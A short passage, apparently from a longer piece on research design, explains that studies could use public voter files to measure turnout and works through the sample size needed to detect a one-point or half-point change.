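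Either study could also check public voter files, which record whether people voted but not whom they chose. Any effect on turnout would be hard to detect because it is likely to be small. If about half of people normally vote, a simple experiment would need roughly 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change. A half-point change would require about four times as many.
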